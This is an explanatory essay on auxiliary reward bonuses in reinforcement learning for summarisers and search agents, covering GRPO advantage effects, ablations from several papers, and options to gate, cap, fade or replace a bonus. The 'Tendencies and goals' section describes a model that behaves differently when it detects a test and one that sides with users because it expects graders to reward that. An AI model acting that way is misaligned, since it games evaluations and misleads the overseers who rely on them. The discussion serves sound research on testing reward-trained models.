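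Setting the bonus weight to zero may not quickly undo the habit of writing lead-style summaries, because GRPO learns from reward differences within a group. If 45% of summaries are lead-style, almost every group of eight contains at least one that isn't. At 99%, only about 8% of groups do. In the other groups, the main reward can still differ between lead-style summaries, but there is no other style to reinforce.

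A policy can also learn a habit that is stronger than its bonus justifies. Three lead sentences earn 0.15, so a policy that had learned the newspaper's reward accurately would give up at most 0.15 of main reward to include them. The designers can test this on documents with reference summaries. They group the documents by how much the best later sentences outscore the opening on ROUGE, then plot how often the policy still selects the opening. The policy can't see the reference, so it will inevitably make some mistakes when the gap is near 0.15. If it still usually selects the opening when the gap is 0.25, the habit is too strong.

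### Tendencies and goals

A sceptic could object that a simple extractive summariser doesn't pursue anything. It scores each sentence and selects the one with the highest score. It tends to select early sentences, but on this view, calling that tendency a goal adds nothing to the description.

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test of whether a policy is goal-directed. It compares how probable the policy's behaviour would be if it were optimising some reward with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, their method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to a policy that always walked to where the goal used to be, wherever it started. It gave 7% to a policy that had memorised one route and got lost from other starting points. The first policy could find new routes to the same place. A program that scores sentences has no routes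 to find, so for most extractive summarisers, "it aims for early sentences" and "it gives early sentences high scores" seem to predict the same summaries. The researchers concede that their calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

The distinction matters more for summarisers built on large language models, because it affects how far designers can trust a test. A tendency operates the same way whether or not anyone is checking, so if a simple scorer picks the right sentences from 500 shuffled articles, it will probably do so on the next 500. A reward-seeking model might pass because the shuffled text looks like a test of lead bias, then go back to favouring opening sentences in ordinary use. Højmark and colleagues saw a related problem when they stated preferences in the prompt, where one model sided with the users because it predicted that graders would reward this.

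Designers who use such a model should therefore test it on natural documents as well as shuffled ones. They can also try an easier version of the moved bonus by telling the model that graders reward closing sentences while the editors want the main facts. If the summaries then shift towards the ending, the model is following the grader over the editors. If they don't, the model may be ignoring the grader or may have detected the test, and only the more laborious method with invented documents might show which.

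## Keeping, limiting or removing the bonus

In the invented results of the matched runs, the bonus raised the share of lead sentences by 8 percentage points on news and by 27 on council minutes. The newspaper's designers now have six options. In the table, t is the training step, m is a minimum main reward, c is the largest bonus allowed, and M′ is a new main reward.

| Option | Total reward | Main weakness |
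|---|---|---|
| Keep | M + w · B | Favours lead sentences even where the lead is a poor summary |
| Gate | M + w · B if M is at least m, otherwise M | Still changes the order of the summaries that pass |
| Cap | M + the smaller of w · B and c | Can still reverse two summaries whose main rewards differ by less than c |
| Fade | M + w(t) · B, with w(t) falling to zero | The habit can outlast the bonus |
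| Replace | M′ | The new reward has faults of its own |
| Drop | M | Loses any help the bonus gave |

Designers should drop the bonus if it doesn't help readers answer more questions from the summaries. If it improves summaries of news but harms summaries of meeting minutes, a gate or a cap may preserve the benefit for news. Fading the bonus out suits cases where it speeds up early training but doesn't improve the final summaries. If the bonus makes up for something ROUGE can't measure, that is a reason to look for a better main reward. Keeping the bonus unchanged makes sense only if it helps on every kind of document the system will summarise, which might be true for a newspaper that summarises only its own news stories.

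### Plausible bonuses that did not help

Search agents provide the clearest ablations, because their answers are right or wrong. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, trained a language model to answer hard questions by searching the web. They had built each question from linked Wikipedia entries, so they knew which people, places and things the agent had to find along the way. That made it easy to write a bonus for wrong answers that were on the right track:

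reward = the smaller of (correct + w × recall) and 1

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and recall is the share of the necessary entries that appeared in the agent's search results. (The printed formula takes the larger of the two, which would give every attempt at least 1, but the text describes a cap.) With a weight of 0.9, the average reward during training was about 0.2 higher than with no bonus. Accuracy during training showed no significant difference, and these are the percentages of correct answers on three benchmarks afterwards:

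| Benchmark | No bonus | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Xbench-DS | 40.9 | 39.6 | 37.5 |

Each of the six scores is lower with the bonus than without it, even though the bonus looks like a success on the reward curve alone. The gaps are small, and BrowseComp-ZH has only 289 questions, so this is weak evidence of harm.

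Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agent could not tell which search had earned the bonus because the bonus came at the end, and that the training questions were easy enough for the main reward to teach most of the skills. Another possible reason is the way GRPO, which they used, calculates advantages. Suppose one of four attempts is correct and the three wrong ones found all, half and none of the entries. Without the bonus, the correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. With a bonus weight of 0.9, the rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.45 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.04, +0.79, −0.35 and −1.48, so training reinforces the wrong attempt that found all the entries about three quarters as strongly as the correct one.

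Penalties can fail in a similar way. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied search agents trained only on whether their final answer was correct. For the smaller of two models, attempts that skipped the search, repeated a query or sent a malformed one ended in a correct answer 20% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. A penalty for bad searching therefore looked like an obvious improvement.

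The researchers tested it in a two-stage method. In the first stage, the agent got a reward of 1 if its search results contained the answer, and in the second it got a reward only for answering correctly. They then added a penalty of 0.2 to the first stage for attempts with faulty searches. Here are the smaller model's average scores over seven benchmarks, where 1 would mean that every answer was correct:

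| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.336 |
| Search first, then answers | 0.363 |
| The same, with the penalty | 0.347 |
| The same, with a reward for the share of results containing the answer | 0.354 |
| Search and answers together, half the weight each | 0.350 |

At the end of the first stage, 5.1% of attempts had faulty searches with the penalty, compared with 14.6% without it. But after about 40 training steps, the penalised agent was finding the answer less often than the unpenalised one. Wang and colleagues think the penalty limited its searching. That seems plausible, since searching less is an easy way to avoid repeating a query. Hard questions may also have caused some of the faulty searches, in which case suppressing those searches would not make the questions easier.

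The agent without the penalty largely corrected the fault in the second stage, when its rate of faulty searches fell from 14.6% to 7.0% with only correct answers to train on. The harm from the penalty is less certain. Scores with the penalty were lower on six benchmarks and equal on the seventh, but over a third of the total drop comes from Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions on which the gap is about five answers.

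### Gating the bonus on a good result

A gate withholds the bonus from outputs that fail at the main task. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, wanted a search agent to keep trying new queries when the first ones failed. A bonus for every search would have encouraged pointless searching, so they multiplied it by the reward for the answer:

bonus = the smaller of (0.005 × number of tool calls) and 0.15, × answer reward

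A judge model grades each answer at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the answer reward is 0.9 times the grade. A wrong answer gets no bonus, however long the agent searched, and the bonus stops growing after 30 calls.

Ignoring the separate penalties for bad formatting and repetition, this bonus can't lift an answer above one with a better grade. It raises the answer reward by at most 15%, while each grade is at least a third higher than the one below it. An answer graded 0.75 gets at most 0.675 × 1.15 ≈ 0.78, while a fully correct answer gets 0.90 even with no searches.

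When answers are equally good, however, the bonus determines which one scores higher. Suppose two attempts reach the right answer, one after 4 tool calls and the other after 20. The first gets 0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918 and the second 0.9 × 1.10 = 0.990. If all the attempts in a group are correct, training favours the ones that searched more, although a user would usually prefer the quicker ones. Group normalisation can turn these small reward differences into advantages as large as those from big differences.

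The trained agent answered 59.8% of the XBench questions correctly, compared with 51.1% for the model it started from. Nong and colleagues kept the bonus in all their ablations, so how much it contributed to that gain is unknown. The ablations varied how much text the agent could hold and whether it discarded old search results. Discarding them raised the average number of tool calls from 29.5 to 54.9. The bonus can't directly explain the calls beyond the thirtieth, because it adds no reward for them.

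A gated novelty bonus does have a matched run. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a language model on logic puzzles and tested it on competition mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model carry out long calculations more persistently, but on the mathematics problems it reduced how often the model tried out a guess by 70% and how often it backed out of a dead end by 80%. To preserve these habits, the researchers rewarded unusual solutions:

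bonus = 0.1 × z if the solution is correct, otherwise 0

The bonus depends on how improbable a solution's 100 most surprising tokens were under the model from before reinforcement learning. This is measured in standard deviations from the average of the correct solutions to the same puzzle and cut off at −2 and +2, which keeps the bonus between −0.2 and +0.2. The bonus is therefore at most a fifth of the reward of 1 for a correct solution. Partly correct boards and formatting earn further rewards. A correct solution can still lose reward if its tokens are less surprising than average. If only two attempts are correct, one gets a positive bonus and the other an equally large negative one, even if they hardly differ.

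On 100 hard olympiad problems with 32 attempts each, the model trained with the bonus solved 36 at least once and the model trained without it solved 29. Both models solved 20 of the problems, while 16 were solved only with the bonus and 9 only without it. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 23% of the time. The bonus still had the intended effect on behaviour, since backtracking returned to its earlier level and guessing to about 60% of its earlier level.

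It also had a cost on the puzzles themselves:

| Puzzle | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 79.5% | 46.0% |
| Pattern | 53.5% | 66.7% |
| Undead | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Galaxies | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Average | 63.8% | 56.8% |

The right-hand column comes from the training step with the best mathematics results, but even at the step with the best puzzle results, the average was only 58.4%. Although only correct solutions could earn the bonus, the model produced fewer of them. A gate controls which outputs get the extra reward but does not directly control how often the policy succeeds.

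Maniparambil and colleagues had chosen the weight and type of bonus in smaller pilots. A bonus for spreading probability more evenly over possible words peaked at 28%, tying with the novelty bonus, but got worse after the fifth training step. Two variants that adjusted the advantages in a similar way ended at 17% and 14%, below the baseline.

A gate can also act on the advantages. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a confidence for each sentence that matched how consistently they made the same claim when asked again. The models also predicted how well they had done this. The researchers multiplied the part of the advantage based on this match by 1 + Z, but only for answers with an above-average match. Z is close to 1 if the model's prediction was accurate.

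On a scale from 0 to 1, the match for a version of Llama 3.1 rose from 0.77 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.84 with the multiplier. For a version of Qwen3, it rose from 0.51 to 0.83. The Qwen3 gain probably overstates the multiplier's benefit, because the ordinary run went badly, leaving the model below the 0.54 it scored before any training. Like the other gates, the multiplier can change the order among good answers. An answer with an advantage of 0.10 and a Z of 0.5 ends up with 0.15, behind one with an advantage of 0.08 and a Z of 1, which gets 0.16.

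*Multi-Reward Hacking* compared a gated reward with a plain sum, and the gated reward did much better. In its worked example, the plain sum favoured answers that were always short but correct only 10% of the time over answers that were correct 91% of the time. With the gate, the short answers averaged a reward of 0.1 × 2 = 0.20, and the mostly correct ones averaged at least 0.92.

A summary has no such clear line between right and wrong. The newspaper could give the bonus only to summaries with a main reward of at least 0.30. The attendance list, at 0.20, would then get no bonus, and the report of the vote would have the higher total reward. But ROUGE scores vary from one document to the next, and an attendance list that scored 0.31 on other minutes would get the bonus.

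Multiplying the main reward M by a bonus factor avoids the threshold. If the total is M × (1 + 0.05 × number of lead sentences), the attendance list scores 0.20 × 1.15 = 0.23, below the vote at 0.30. The anecdote at the top of the hospital feature scores 0.29, below the findings at 0.33. All four test pairs from before training are now in the right order. But an opening with a main reward of 0.40 scores 0.46, above a summary from further down with 0.45, so the bonus still decides which of two good summaries ranks higher. That is acceptable only if the designers want to favour openings when the main rewards are close.

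### Capping the bonus

Developers can also use the test pairs to choose a cap. The smallest gap that the newspaper's bonus wrongly reversed was 0.08, between the findings and the anecdote, so any cap below 0.08 keeps all four pairs in order. With a cap of 0.05, a summary gets the full bonus for its first lead sentence and nothing more for the second or third. But the bonus can still reverse the order of two summaries whose main rewards differ by 0.03, and group normalisation can undo the effect of a small cap when the main rewards in a group are nearly equal.

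If a bonus can be negative as well as positive, its whole range counts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEEDS*, trained a search agent that sees short previews of documents and chooses which ones to open. A correct answer earns 1. On top of that, the agent gets

- 0.15 for each new useful document it opens
- −0.05 for each useless one it opens
- −0.15 for each useful one it saw in a preview and left closed, if its answer is wrong

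and the total of these is limited to between −0.6 and +0.6.

A wrong answer can score higher than a correct one, because the bonus ranges from −0.6 to +0.6, a spread of 1.2, while a correct answer earns 1. An agent that answers correctly after opening 12 useless documents gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. One that opens four useful documents, misses none and answers wrongly gets 0.6. Limits of ±0.49 would have kept every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. The problem is probably rare, since the agent opened only about two documents per question by the end of training.

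Other parts of this design are more careful. The agent gets each part of the bonus at the step where it chose the documents, which addresses one of the explanations for InfoAgent's failure. The program that calculates the bonus ignores text the agent wrote, so the agent can't earn any bonus by inventing search results. The evaluation counts only correct answers, so the bonus can't inflate the reported score.

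During training, the share of visible useful documents that the agent opened rose from 32% to 74% on one set of questions and from 42% to 88% on another. Average benchmark accuracy rose from 37.1% to 39.3%, but that gain is for the training as a whole. Without a run with the bonus weight set to zero, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from better document selection or whether the bonus was needed to improve selection.

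### Fading the bonus out

A simple schedule lowers the weight in a straight line:

w(t) = w₀ × (1 − t/T) until step T, and 0 afterwards

If the newspaper starts the weight at 0.05 and sets T to 500, the weight falls below 0.027 at about step 235. From then on, the total reward ranks all four test pairs correctly. After step 500, the policy trains on the main reward alone.

The closest thing to a test of fading a bonus is Wang and colleagues' two-stage method, which switches abruptly from one reward to the other. It scored 0.363 on average, compared with 0.350 for mixing the two rewards throughout, which suggests that separating them in time works better. The method isn't quite the same as fading a bonus, because its first stage didn't reward correct answers.

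Wang and colleagues recommend switching to the second stage at the last saved version before the share of correct answers falls. In the first stage, that share rose for about 50 steps and then fell abruptly, while the agent kept getting better at finding documents that contained the answer. The team tried starting the second stage from steps 50, 100 and 200. Once the fall had begun, the agent needed much more training to recover, and that training was less stable.

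The newspaper can do the same by plotting the main reward without the bonus, separately for news and minutes, and ending the fade early if either curve turns down. It should also track the share of lead-style summaries. If nearly every summary copies the opening by the time the bonus reaches zero, the habit is likely to stay. Fading is therefore a poor way to fix a summariser that already has a strong habit of copying the opening. Retraining from the starting model is safer, as it is when the designers drop the bonus.

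### Replacing the main reward

Sometimes a bonus exists because the main reward misses something important. Summarisers that were supposed to write new text mostly copied phrases from the article, so Kryściński and colleagues added a reward for phrases that did not appear there in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018). The resulting summaries contained clearly more new phrasing, with ROUGE scores and human ratings comparable to those of the best systems of the time.

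The bonus did what its formula specified, but comparable ratings are a modest result if the aim was summaries that people like better. New phrasing is also an unreliable sign of quality, because good paraphrases and false statements both contain word sequences that aren't in the source. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the model that paraphrased more also made more factual errors.

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm and colleagues changed the main reward instead. They argued that people often give low ratings to summaries with high ROUGE scores, and trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries. The model scores a summary using only the summary and its source document, without a reference summary. People rated summaries from systems trained on this reward higher than those from systems trained on ROUGE.

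Training a reward model on human ratings is the more thorough solution when designers keep adding bonuses to correct ROUGE. It costs more, since people have to rate summaries, and it mostly shifts the problem to the new reward. A policy can exploit a reward model too, and raters who like copied openings will pass that preference on to it. The newspaper would have to run its test pairs on the new reward and check whether moving a key paragraph to the top of an article raises the score. It could also ask for extra ratings on features and minutes, where the old bonus went wrong.

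### What to report about a bonus

Whichever option the designers choose, other people should be able to check the decision. That takes five pieces of information.

A report on a bonus needs to include the full formula, with every constant, gate and limit, and the point in the episode when the policy receives the bonus. Readers can spot the error in InfoAgent's formula only because the paper also explains the cap in words.

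A description of the bonus needs to include its weight, but a weight such as 0.05 is hard to interpret on its own. The description also needs the settings that determine the weight's effect, including the strength of the KL penalty, the number of summaries in a group and whether the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation.

The pilot data should cover every weight and alternative the designers tried, including the failures, and give the number of documents of each kind and the number of training runs. Otherwise a reader can't judge how much of the chosen option's success was due to luck.

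The designers should get the result at weight zero from a matched run, scored without the bonus on documents that weren't used to choose the weight. If they couldn't do this run, they should say so and shouldn't claim that the bonus helps.

The report should describe the summariser's behaviour as well as its scores, separately for each kind of document. For the newspaper, it should give the share of lead sentences with and without the bonus, the results on shuffled articles, and the number of questions readers could answer. An average over the archive would hide the figures for meeting minutes, which the town council needs.
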